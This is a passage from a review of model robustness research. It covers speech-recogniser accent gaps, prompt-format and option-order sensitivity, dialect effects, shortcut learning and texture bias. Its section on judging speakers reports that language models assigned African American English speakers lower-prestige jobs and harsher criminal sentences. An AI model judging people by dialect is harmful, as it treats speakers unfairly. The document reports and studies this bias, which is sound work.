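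Speaking style can matter more than accent. *Decoding disparities* tested recognisers on conversations that home-visit nurses had with Black and white patients. Amazon's general recogniser had a WER of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words and 37% on utterances of more than eleven. This was mainly because it assigned words to the wrong speaker when people talked quickly or over each other, which counted as an error even if it transcribed the words correctly. A group of patients who give shorter answers would therefore have a higher error rate even if their accents caused no errors.

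### Has the gap narrowed?

Metzger and colleagues tested 16 recognisers released between October 2021 and November 2025, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech to Meta's Omnilingual. They used eight datasets from four collections of accented English, and the recognisers' developers had not used any of them for testing. In each dataset, they compared a standard accent with the accent with the highest average error rate. The standard was mainstream US English in seven datasets and southern British English in the eighth.

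The average gap over the 16 systems ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish speakers compared with southern British ones, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers compared with Americans reading *The Little Prince*. To test for progress, the researchers computed the rank correlation between a system's release date and its gap. A value of −1 would mean every new system had a smaller gap than the one before. The gap narrowed significantly in only two datasets, with correlations of −0.75 for the British and Irish recordings and −0.60 for the read sentences of L2-ARCTIC. Even in these two, the system that did best on Vietnamese speakers in L2-ARCTIC had a gap of 10 points, and the newest system's gap for Irish speakers was back at the four-year average of about 9 points.

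For each pair of systems in which the later one had a higher error rate on an accent, the researchers also recorded the increase. The table gives the averages of these increases in percentage points.

| Dataset | Accent with highest error | Average increase | Average increase for standard accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-ARCTIC, read | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| L2-ARCTIC, spontaneous | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
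| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| British and Irish recordings | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Hearing-test sentences, list 1 | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| Hearing-test sentences, list 2 | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

The difference was statistically significant in every dataset except the Speech Accent Archive and the British and Irish recordings. The largest increase between successive systems was 65 points, for Nkore speakers on the second list of hearing-test sentences. It occurred between the second version of Whisper (December 2022) and Meta's MMS (May 2023).

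Metzger and colleagues blame the way developers test their systems. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the recognisers' technical reports covered a range of English accents, but developers tested every system on mainstream US English. They would notice if a new system did worse on American speakers, but might miss a much larger decline for others. Canary-Qwen, for instance, led a public leaderboard of multilingual recognisers, but on one list of sentences read by Nkore speakers, its error rate was 6.7 points higher than that of the first Whisper, released almost three years earlier.

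This argument has several problems. The researchers chose the comparison accents for their high error rates, so the gaps reflect the worst-served speakers, not typical ones. Some accents also have only a handful of speakers, so a few people who are hard to transcribe can make an accent the worst in its dataset. The jumps also affect which accents are chosen, because a single increase of 65 points adds about 4 points to an accent's average over 16 systems and makes it more likely to be selected.

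However, the choice of accents doesn't fully explain why US English looked stable. The researchers also ranked all the accents in each dataset by their average increase. Seven datasets, with between 7 and 22 accents each, included US English, and it was among the three most stable accents in all of them. It would therefore have looked stable next to most of the other accents too.

The second problem is that the 16 systems aren't successive versions of one product. MMS was an attempt to cover more than 1,000 languages, and its developers reported that Whisper did better on some standard tests. Nobody who used Whisper had to switch to MMS, so the 65-point jump shows what can happen to someone who changes recognisers without testing the new one, not that the technology as a whole got worse. One weak system can also count several times in the averages. MMS was the fifth in the series, so it could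 contribute up to four pairs for each accent.

High error rates can also change by more percentage points. If a new system doubled every error rate, an accent at 3% would get worse by 3 points and an accent at 20% by 20 points. US English had low error rates throughout, so its increases in points would be small even if developers had neglected it as much as the others. Users experience the increase in points, but because the study compares only that, it is weak evidence that testing habits are the cause.

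There may still have been progress in the six datasets that showed no significant trend. With 16 systems, a correlation has to reach about −0.5 to be significant, so the test could easily miss moderate progress. Four of the datasets also come from one collection, with the same group of speakers. The spontaneous speech in L2-ARCTIC is a particularly weak test, because one of the study's authors made its only American recording. The study does show that large gaps persisted for some accents in systems released as late as November 2025, and that a newer recogniser can be much worse than an older one for a particular group.

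### Accent directions inside a recogniser

A recogniser's features might contain information about accent that it doesn't need for transcription. If so, removing that information could make the recogniser fairer. *ACES* (Parekh, 2026) tested this on a small version of wav2vec 2.0, using 100 recordings from each of seven accent groups. The word error rate ranged from 19.4% for US speakers to 40.7% for Indian speakers, a gap of 21.3 points.

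Parekh first found directions in the features that distinguish the accents. He averaged the third layer's features over each recording, which gave 768 numbers per recording, and trained a simple linear classifier to predict the accent from them. Eight directions were enough to identify the accent correctly 96.3% of the time. They form the columns of a matrix U, and UUᵀh is the part of a feature vector h that lies along them.

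The second step was an adversarial attack. Parekh added a disturbance δ to the waveform x, about 60 decibels quieter than the speech and too faint to hear, and adjusted it over 80 steps to increase

L(x + δ) + β‖UUᵀ(h(x + δ) − h(x))‖²

Here L is the recogniser's loss, and the second term rewards disturbances that move the features along the accent directions. For comparison, he also ran the attack without the second term, and separately with eight random directions in place of the accent directions.

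| Attack | WER, US speakers | WER, Indian speakers | Gap between best and worst accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 40.7% | 21.3 points |
| No chosen directions | 28.4% | 56.7% | 29.7 points |
| Random directions | 23.2% | 54.1% | 30.9 points |
| Accent directions | 24.5% | 56.3% | 31.8 points |

The accent directions increased the gap by 10.5 points, but random directions increased it by 9.6, so most of the effect has nothing to do with accent. The remaining 0.9 points may still be real. The accent directions did more harm than the random ones for six of the seven accents, by 1.3 points on average over all seven, and this difference disappeared when Parekh derived the directions from shuffled accent labels. With a disturbance five times as strong, the 0.9-point difference in the gap grew to 4.8 points. It is clearer that speakers who already have high error rates lose the most accuracy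 under almost any disturbance.

In the third step, Parekh halved the part of the features that lay along the accent directions, much as Jung and colleagues damped the effect of brightness changes. The average WER rose from 32.7% to 33.0% and the gap from 21.3 to 21.7 points. These increases are too small to show that the halving did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

Parekh's explanation is that the same features distinguish accents and speech sounds. The vowel that identifies a speaker as Welsh may also distinguish one word from another, so a recogniser that ignores it loses useful information. Some of the directions may instead represent microphones or background noise. The recordings came from volunteers, and Parekh did not control for differences in recording conditions between the accent groups.

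### Training on accented speech

A more promising remedy is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a recogniser on the speech it handles badly. Madden, Stone and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*, did this with about 42 hours of hand-transcribed songs. Whisper Large, which they did not fine-tune, had a WER of 89% on the songs. The smaller Whisper Medium reached 30% after fine-tuning on 40 hours.

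The two figures come from different models, so this isn't a before-and-after comparison. The difference also reflects more than accent, because Jamaican Patois is a creole language with its own grammar and vocabulary, and the recordings have music in the background. Some of the 89% may also come from spelling, since a recogniser that identifies a Patois word but spells it the English way is marked wrong.

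Madden and colleagues trained four sizes of Whisper on 20, 35 and 40 hours and fitted a formula to the twelve results. With M as the number of parameters and D as the hours of training data,

WER = 158.06 × M^(−0.255) × D^(−0.269)

According to this formula, doubling the data multiplies the WER by 2^(−0.269), or about 0.83, a 17% reduction. Halving the WER would take about 13 times as much data. But the formula is based on a narrow range of data and gives every model the same percentage improvement. When the data doubled from 20 to 40 hours, the WER fell by 11% for the smallest model (from 79% to 70%) and by 25% for Whisper Medium (from 40% to 30%). Large models may therefore need less additional data than the formula predicts.

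Fine-tuning all of a model's weights can make it worse at speech that it used to handle well. An adapter reduces this risk by leaving the original weights W₀ unchanged and adding a small correction:

W = W₀ + αBA

B and A are long, thin matrices, so the correction has few adjustable numbers. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix and an adapter of width 16, the correction has about 4% as many adjustable numbers as the weight matrix.

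In *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition*, Bagat, Illina and Vincent (2025) trained a separate adapter for each of the six accents in L2-ARCTIC. They added these to the encoder of a small version of Whisper and gave the decoder one adapter for all accents. If the speaker's accent is unknown, the recogniser uses the average of the six encoder adapters. The table compares this with other kinds of training, tested on speakers and sentences that were not in the training data. The last column shows the WER for native speakers reading audiobooks.

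| Training | WER, accented speech | WER, native speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| All weights | 12.2% | 7.9% |
| One adapter for all accents | 12.3% | 6.3% |
| One adapter per accent | 11.8% | 5.8% |

The separate adapters removed about one error in seven without making the recogniser noticeably worse on native speech. The gain is modest, but each adapter had learned from less than three hours of speech by three people. When the researchers specified the accent in advance, the best setting gave half the weight to that accent's adapter and shared the rest among the other five. Using only the matching adapter was worse than averaging all six. Bagat and colleagues suggest that mixing the adapters keeps each one from relying too much on the details of its own training data.

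In *Beyond WER*, Husain, Pandey and Singh (2026) report larger gains with more data. They work for Stimuler, a language-learning company, and trained adapters for learners of English in three regions, using about 9,000 utterances for each. The adapters cut the WER of the base model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, from 11.0% to 6.0% for India, from 13.2% to 7.4% for Indonesia and from 16.8% to 10.0% for Latin America.

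Only part of this improvement comes from recognising accents better. The reference transcripts include hesitations such as "um", which the base model usually left out and the adapters learned to write. In the Indian recordings, the share of hesitations transcribed rose from 5% to 77%. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the transcripts for both training and testing, and people checked only 750 of them, so the adapters could also score better by copying that model's transcription style.

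### Do gains on one accent reach others?

Bagat and colleagues tested this by leaving each of the six accents out of the training data in turn and testing on it. Recognisers with adapters made significantly fewer errors than the original Whisper on every left-out accent except Hindi. It made little difference whether they had one adapter for all the training accents or one for each. Fine-tuning all the weights improved results on the training accents but made the recogniser worse than the original Whisper on accents that were left out.

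Some of the adapters' gain on new accents may come from learning the style of the text or the sound of the recordings rather than the accents, since all the speakers in L2-ARCTIC read the same kind of sentences for the same project. Testing the adapters on the same accents in a different collection would show how much of the gain remains.

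## Do language models fail when only the wording or dialect changes?

Language models sometimes fail when only the wording or dialect changes, but the strongest recent models fail this way much less than models from 2023 did. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test with three prompts. The first asked for the answer, the second told the model to reason in set steps as an expert instructor, and the third demanded a single letter. GPT-5's accuracy was 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. In 2023, changes in punctuation, spacing and capital letters moved some models' accuracy by more than 70 percentage points on certain tasks. Dialect tests have found losses of up to 20 points, but those tests used models from 2024 or earlier.

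### What counts as a small change to text

Text has no equivalent of pixel distance. The number of changed letters is a poor measure because adding the three letters of "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace almost every word and preserve it. Researchers therefore define small changes by type, such as spelling errors, formatting, the order of answer options, paraphrases, new names or numbers, and dialect. New numbers are a special case because they change the right answer but not the method for finding it.

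A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, in which common words usually have a token of their own. It might split a question and a misspelled version of it like this:

Is / this / definitely / safe / ?

Is / this / defin / ately / safe / ?

The misspelling replaces one familiar token with two that rarely occur together. Formatting matters too, because "Answer:" and "ANSWER:" usually consist of different tokens, as do a space and a line break. Reordering the options keeps nearly the same tokens but changes their positions and the letter in front of each option. A paraphrase replaces many tokens. A new name may take one token or several. Long numbers often take several, which can make arithmetic harder. A dialect may leave out words, as in "they almost alike", or put common words in an order that is rare in the training data.

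When the wording or dialect changes, a language model computes different features from the first layer on. Nothing in its design guarantees that it will give the same answer, so it has to learn from examples which versions are equivalent.

### Chance and changed meaning

A sound test needs two controls. The first, as with altered pictures, is to run the unchanged prompt again to see how much the answers vary by chance. If a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, two tries with the same prompt will give one right and one wrong answer 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

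Ku asked every question five times. GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 92.8% of the questions, but a small model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, did so on only 35.3%. When Ku shuffled the answer options, the small model got 150 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 158 right that it had previously got wrong. Chance probably explains most of these changes, rather than sensitivity to order, since the model's answers varied so much without any shuffling. For GPT-5, the shuffling changed the result on only five questions.

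The second control is to check that the change preserves the right answer, ideally by having people answer both versions. If the answer should be the same but people disagree about one version, a model's apparent error on that version may be a reasonable reading of the question. When the change replaces the numbers in a problem, the tester also has to check that the arithmetic hasn't become harder.

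### Prompt formatting

The classic study of formatting is by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and varied only the layout of the prompt: the separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering of options. The instructions, worked examples and questions stayed the same. For each task they drew ten plausible formats at random and computed the spread, where m(pᵢ) is the accuracy with format pᵢ:

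spread = maxᵢ m(pᵢ) − minᵢ m(pᵢ)

The median spread was 7.5 points. For the LLaMA-2 models, a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points. The largest spread was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter version. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 over a larger set of 320 formats. The spread persisted with larger models and more worked examples.

The format also affected which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, switching to another format put the other model ahead by at least two points 14% of the time. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so testers can't solve the problem by finding one format that works well for all models.

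A spread is the gap between the best format and the worst, so it overstates what a typical user loses. But it understates the full range, because users could choose many formats beyond the ten tested.

Formatting seems to matter less for newer models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison of plain text and three structured layouts, in which more capable models were less sensitive to formatting but still affected by it. In Ku's test, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between prompts for each of the six large models. However, five of them scored about 97% or more, which leaves little room for a difference to show.

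*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) argues that such stability partly reflects easy tests. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points when it had to follow a required output structure. The comparison included a prose prompt with the same information, so longer instructions don't explain the loss. But a required structure also gives the model a second task, whereas Sclar and colleagues changed only how the same request looked.

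A model's accuracy can also stay stable across prompt formats on hard tests. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested models on calculating how electricity flows through a grid. With each of four prompt formats, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 5% of the right values in 37% to 38% of cases. Its average error still varied, from 0.515 with the best format to 0.812 with the worst. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with one format in the first 50 cases and with another in 100 new ones. Each prompt ran only once per case, so chance could explain the change.

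### Strict answer matching

Some of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring. If the correct answer is "car" and a model writes "automobile", a program that looks for the exact word marks it wrong. A new prompt can therefore lower a model's score by changing how it phrases a correct answer.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the answers by the usual automatic rules and then had another language model judge whether each answer matched the correct one. The usual method for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compares the probabilities a model gives to the options. Gemma-2's accuracy under this method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when the language model judged the answers. Using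 the judge also raised the average rank correlation between model rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models.

A better scoring program can have the same effect. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the program recognises equivalent formulas, the automatic scores were about as stable as the judge's. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) similarly found, in 140,000 outputs from four models, that differences in accuracy between formats depended strongly on whether the scoring program could extract an answer.

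This objection explains much of the variation in average scores, but not all the variation in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the answers were right under some templates and wrong under others. As with rotated photographs, the average can stay stable because different templates cause errors on different questions. Some of these differences may be random, although the researchers turned off random sampling.

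A language model used as a judge can also be sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models choose the better of two responses, using two judging prompts with the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both prompts for eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did for seven of ten. This test is tiny, and choosing the better response is more subjective than checking an answer against a known solution. When Hua and colleagues replaced their Gemini judge with a GPT model, the accuracies barely changed.

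Whether it is unfair to require an exact match depends on how the answer will be used. A person can understand "automobile" in place of "car", but a program that expects one of four letters may stop working if the model writes a sentence.

### The order of answer options

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reordered the answer options in five tests for GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. They looked for the best and worst order for each question. On logical deduction, GPT-4 scored 92.3% with the original order, 97.3% with the best orders and 84.2% with the worst. On abstract algebra, it scored 57%, 80% and 27% respectively. InstructGPT scored 99% on logical deduction with the best orders and 25% with the worst.

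These are worst-case figures, so an ordinary reshuffle wouldn't necessarily lower GPT-4's algebra score by 30 points. A model that guesses will also get most questions right in some order and wrong in another, even if it has no preference for any position. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that position matters mainly when a model rates two or three options as almost equally likely. The gap was larger on tests where the models made more errors, which supports this. One order-sensitive question was about what most items in shops are even when they are on sale, and its options included both "overpriced" and "expensive".

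Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured models' preference for particular answer positions more directly in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. On MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge with four options per question, they put every correct answer at A, then B, then C, then D, and compared the four accuracies. The table shows the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, for models without an extended thinking mode.

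| Model | English, immediate answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step | Arabic, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for most models in English, but large gaps remained in other languages. The Chinese and Arabic tests had 1,425 questions for each position, so chance would typically produce a gap of no more than two or three points. Chance might explain DeepSeek-V4's gaps but not GPT-5.2's 20.8-point gap in Chinese.

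Adding worked examples to the prompt can widen the gap. When Li and colleagues added five and asked for an immediate answer, the gap in English rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. This may be because some letters are the correct answer more often than others in the examples.

Li and colleagues found that an option's position made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, which produces long reasoning before the answer. Ku similarly found that shuffling the options changed the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.1 points each. But *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and found that changing the option order or the position of the right answer mostly shifted scores by more than five points. Models are undecided more often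 on harder questions, which gives position more influence, so reasoning may remove the effect only where it leads to a clear answer.

### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested whether models had learned to solve school arithmetic problems or only to recognise familiar ones. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular public test, into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times, which made 5,000 questions. In a second test, they added a detail that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. For example, a question about how many kiwis someone had picked mentioned that five were smaller than average, and two models subtracted those five. These are some of the results for the 25 models:

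| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names in the questions had little effect on average accuracy, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data, and that some of the original questions may have been in that data.

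They also treat the variation between the 50 sets of questions as a sign of fragility, since Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. But if a model had a constant 79% chance of answering each question correctly, chance alone would give its scores on sets of 100 questions a standard deviation of √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about 4.1 points. Gemma2-9B's standard deviation was 3.0 points, so its scores varied no more than expected from chance.

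The fall in average accuracy is uncertain as well, because the original score rests on only 100 questions. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) criticised the statistics for this reason in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept in a later appendix that the differences aren't statistically significant under these critics' assumptions. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the originals, but this is also weak evidence because they all answered the same 100 questions. If those questions happened to be slightly easy, every model would benefit.

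Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models. They found that the new questions tended to contain larger numbers. To separate this from the effect of unfamiliar wording, they gave each question a score G, the sum of log₁₀ n over all the whole numbers n written in digits. A question with 44 and 58 scores 3.4, and one with 440 and 580 scores 5.4. They then fitted, for each model,

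log-odds of a correct answer = aₖ + bV + cG

where aₖ is the ease of template k, V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and b and c are the effects of being a new version and of larger numbers. Without the term for large numbers, only eight of the 20 models showed a significant change between original and new versions. With it, four of those eight no longer did. A non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no effect, especially with only 100 templates. The models were also the small ones from the 2024 study, so the result corrects the history but says little about current systems.

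### Irrelevant details

The irrelevant-detail test produced much larger losses in accuracy, too large to be due to chance. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new details for 945 questions. With these details added, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked every detail and classed only 117 as irrelevant. On the questions with those details, the loss was between 0 and 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

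Some of the rejected details could change the answer. One was that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed to be worth two points instead of three. A person might reasonably include this in the calculation, so a model that does so isn't necessarily failing to reason.

But the filter may also have removed details that people would ignore. It rejected a statement that bags had held a different weight last season, which most readers would probably set aside when calculating this season's total. A language model did the filtering, and the same details may mislead both it and the models in the test. Claude Opus kept 36% of the details, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, although the losses were still indistinguishable from zero. Having people check the details would be a better test.

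School arithmetic is now so easy for leading models that it can no longer reveal much about their sensitivity to wording.

### Written dialect

Researchers measure how dialect affects a model's understanding by asking it the same questions in standard English and in another variety. They often produce the second version automatically, using programs such as Multi-VALUE, which rewrites standard English by applying grammatical rules from dozens of varieties.

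*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found lower average accuracy on multiple-choice questions when they were written in non-standard English. On questions the models had answered correctly in standard English, switching to Singaporean or African American English lowered accuracy by 5 to 16 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and by 7 to 20 points on MMLU. Singaporean English also raised perplexity the most, which suggests its word sequences were the least familiar to the models.

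Counting only the questions a model first answered correctly exaggerates these losses. If a model had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its accuracy on the ones it got right the first time would fall from 100% to 80% on a second try, even with no change in dialect. The drop in accuracy on the full set of questions is better evidence because it avoids this problem.

*EnDive* (2025) reports smaller losses for a stronger model, GPT-4o. Its accuracy on BoolQ fell from 91.8% in standard English to 88.3% in African American English, and from 91.5% to 88.1% in Singaporean English. On a logic test, it fell from 83.8% to 79.0% in African American English. But GPT-4o-mini did better on arithmetic questions in Indian English (92.1%) than in standard English (88.9%), so a dialect version doesn't always lower accuracy.

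Automatic rewriting can produce sentences that no speaker would say, and it may change the meaning. Real conversations avoid the first problem, but they can differ in topic as well as dialect, so neither method isolates dialect perfectly. According to *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026), Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi (2025) used natural US and Indian English dialogues, alongside converted versions, and found that models were consistently worse at predicting a target word in the Indian English dialogues.

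### Judging the speaker

A model can fully understand a dialect and still treat its speakers differently. Accuracy tests miss this because they only measure whether the model answers correctly. A better test gives the model the same statement in two dialects and asks about the person who made it.

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested whether dialect alone changes language models' decisions about people in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They used texts in African American and standard English that didn't mention race. The models, which included GPT-4, matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal cases, they also convicted these speakers and sentenced them to death more often. Better comprehension wouldn't necessarily correct this bias, since a model has to recognise the dialect, at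 least implicitly, to treat its speakers differently.

Models can also understand a dialect without writing in it. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) note in *DiaLLM* that language models understand dialects increasingly well but still answer in standard, mostly American English. They further trained three families of open models on Australian, Indian and northern British English. Scores on comprehension tests depended mainly on training on dialect text and example answers. A later stage that rewarded preferred responses visibly changed how the models wrote, but the comprehension scores didn't reflect this change.

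## What do the failures reveal about learned features?

The failures show that networks use any feature that predicts the labels in their training data, including features that people ignore or can't see. A failure rarely shows which feature caused it. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for brittleness, and each leads to a prediction that an experiment can check. More than one explanation can be right, because a network uses many features at once.

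| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | Accuracy collapses when a cue stops matching the label | Reverse the link between cue and label |
| Texture over shape | Networks follow texture when the two disagree, and lose more when texture is missing | Combine conflicting cues, or suppress one |
| Non-robust features | The tiny changes that fool one network carry patterns that help another to classify ordinary images | Train on altered images with wrong labels |
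| Misplaced boundaries | Errors lie close to correct answers even when the training data has no bias | Search near correctly classified images |

### Shortcuts in images and text

In a 2020 article, Geirhos and colleagues name two conditions for a shortcut to arise. The training data must contain a cue that happens to accompany the label, and the training method must let the network rely on it, as ordinary training does. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so grass helps to identify them, and networks have failed to recognise a cow on a beach. Another network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Animals also use shortcuts. Rats in one maze experiment seemed to distinguish colours their eyes can barely see, until researchers found that they were smelling the paint.

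If a network depends on a shortcut cue, its accuracy should fall below chance when that cue points to the wrong label. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested this on text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They also tested invariant risk minimisation, a training method designed to keep networks from relying on shortcuts.

In one experiment, a model was trained to classify Amazon book reviews as helpful or unhelpful. The researchers assigned each label a marker word and inserted one of the two markers throughout each review, before common words such as "the" and "of". The marker matched the label in 70% of one group of training reviews and 90% of another. They also gave a fifth of the reviews the wrong label, so that the original text would not be a much better cue than the marker. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy was 81.4% on held-out reviews where the markers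 followed the same pattern as in training. When the marker always pointed to the wrong label, accuracy fell to 11.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

Invariant risk minimisation looks for a rule that suits every group of training data without adjustment. A classifier that relied on the marker should be moderately confident in the 70% group and very confident in the 90% group, so no single level of confidence is best for both. To detect this, the method multiplies the classifier's scores Φ by a number w and checks whether the loss Rₑ in each group e would fall if w moved away from 1. It minimises

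Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(wΦ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The real content of the reviews predicts the label about equally well in both groups, so using it costs little. With this method, accuracy was 75.8% on held-out reviews and 67.2% when the marker was misleading.

Grunenwald and colleagues compared invariant risk minimisation with ordinary training on three sets of texts, using three ways of creating a shortcut. In all nine combinations, invariant risk minimisation did 6.9 to 58.1 points better on data where the shortcut was misleading and 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on held-out data, because the shortcut helps there.

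The researchers got similar results with shortcuts they had not invented. In a collection of biographies, gender is a clue to profession. They selected training data in which gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one group and 80% in the other, and reversed the pattern in the test data. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43% with ordinary training and 79% with invariant risk minimisation. Ordinary training did worst on similar professions, where the rest of the text gives fewer clues. For attorneys and paralegals, its accuracy was 8%, and invariant risk minimisation reached only 47%.

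They also added actors' names to film reviews, putting Morgan Freeman mostly in positive training reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. The ordinary classifier was right on 75.9% of unaltered test reviews, 87.0% of those with a name that matched the label and 57.4% of those with a name that didn't. A strong invariance penalty narrowed the range to 67.1–72.6%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 71.6%.

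These experiments confirm that models trained in the ordinary way will use a shortcut, but they don't show how often deployed language models depend on one. In most of the experiments the cue reversed completely, which is rarer than a cue weakening. The remedy also needs training data divided into groups in which the shortcut's strength differs. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier tests with naturally occurring groups, in which the remedy had no consistent advantage over ordinary training.

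### Texture or shape?

The best-known claim about a specific feature is that image networks recognise objects by texture, such as fur or skin, while people use shape. It comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), who built pictures in which the two cues conflict. They started with 160 photographs of objects from 16 categories and 48 pictures of textures, all of which four standard networks classified correctly. A style-transfer program then redrew the objects with the textures, producing 1,280 cue-conflict images. One shows the outline of a cat covered in elephant skin.

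The researchers counted only answers that matched one of the two cues. With nₛ as the number of shape answers and nₜ as the number of texture answers, the shape share is

nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50. Three other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

Texture is a good cue for classifying ImageNet photographs. The study also used BagNets, networks that can combine information only within small patches of an image. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most objects' outlines, the network's top five labels included the right one for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. The figure for ResNet-50, which can combine information across the whole image, was 92.9%.

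Geirhos and colleagues redrew all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings to make texture useless for identifying objects. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape share of 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after normal training. Training on both kinds of picture, and then briefly on photographs alone, raised accuracy to 76.7%. The network's design therefore doesn't force it to prefer texture.

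*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes what the cue-conflict images measure. The texture pictures also contain colours and parts of outlines. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so it fills more of the picture. People answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have steered them towards shape. A conspicuous cue can also determine the network's answer when cues conflict, even if the network doesn't need that cue to recognise an ordinary photograph.

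They therefore suppressed one cue at a time in 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up parts such as a wheel or an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on unaltered photographs.

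| Viewer | Coarse shuffle | Fine shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50's accuracy fell by far the most when the fine shuffle disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture than those trained on other images, and networks trained on medical images relied more on colour.

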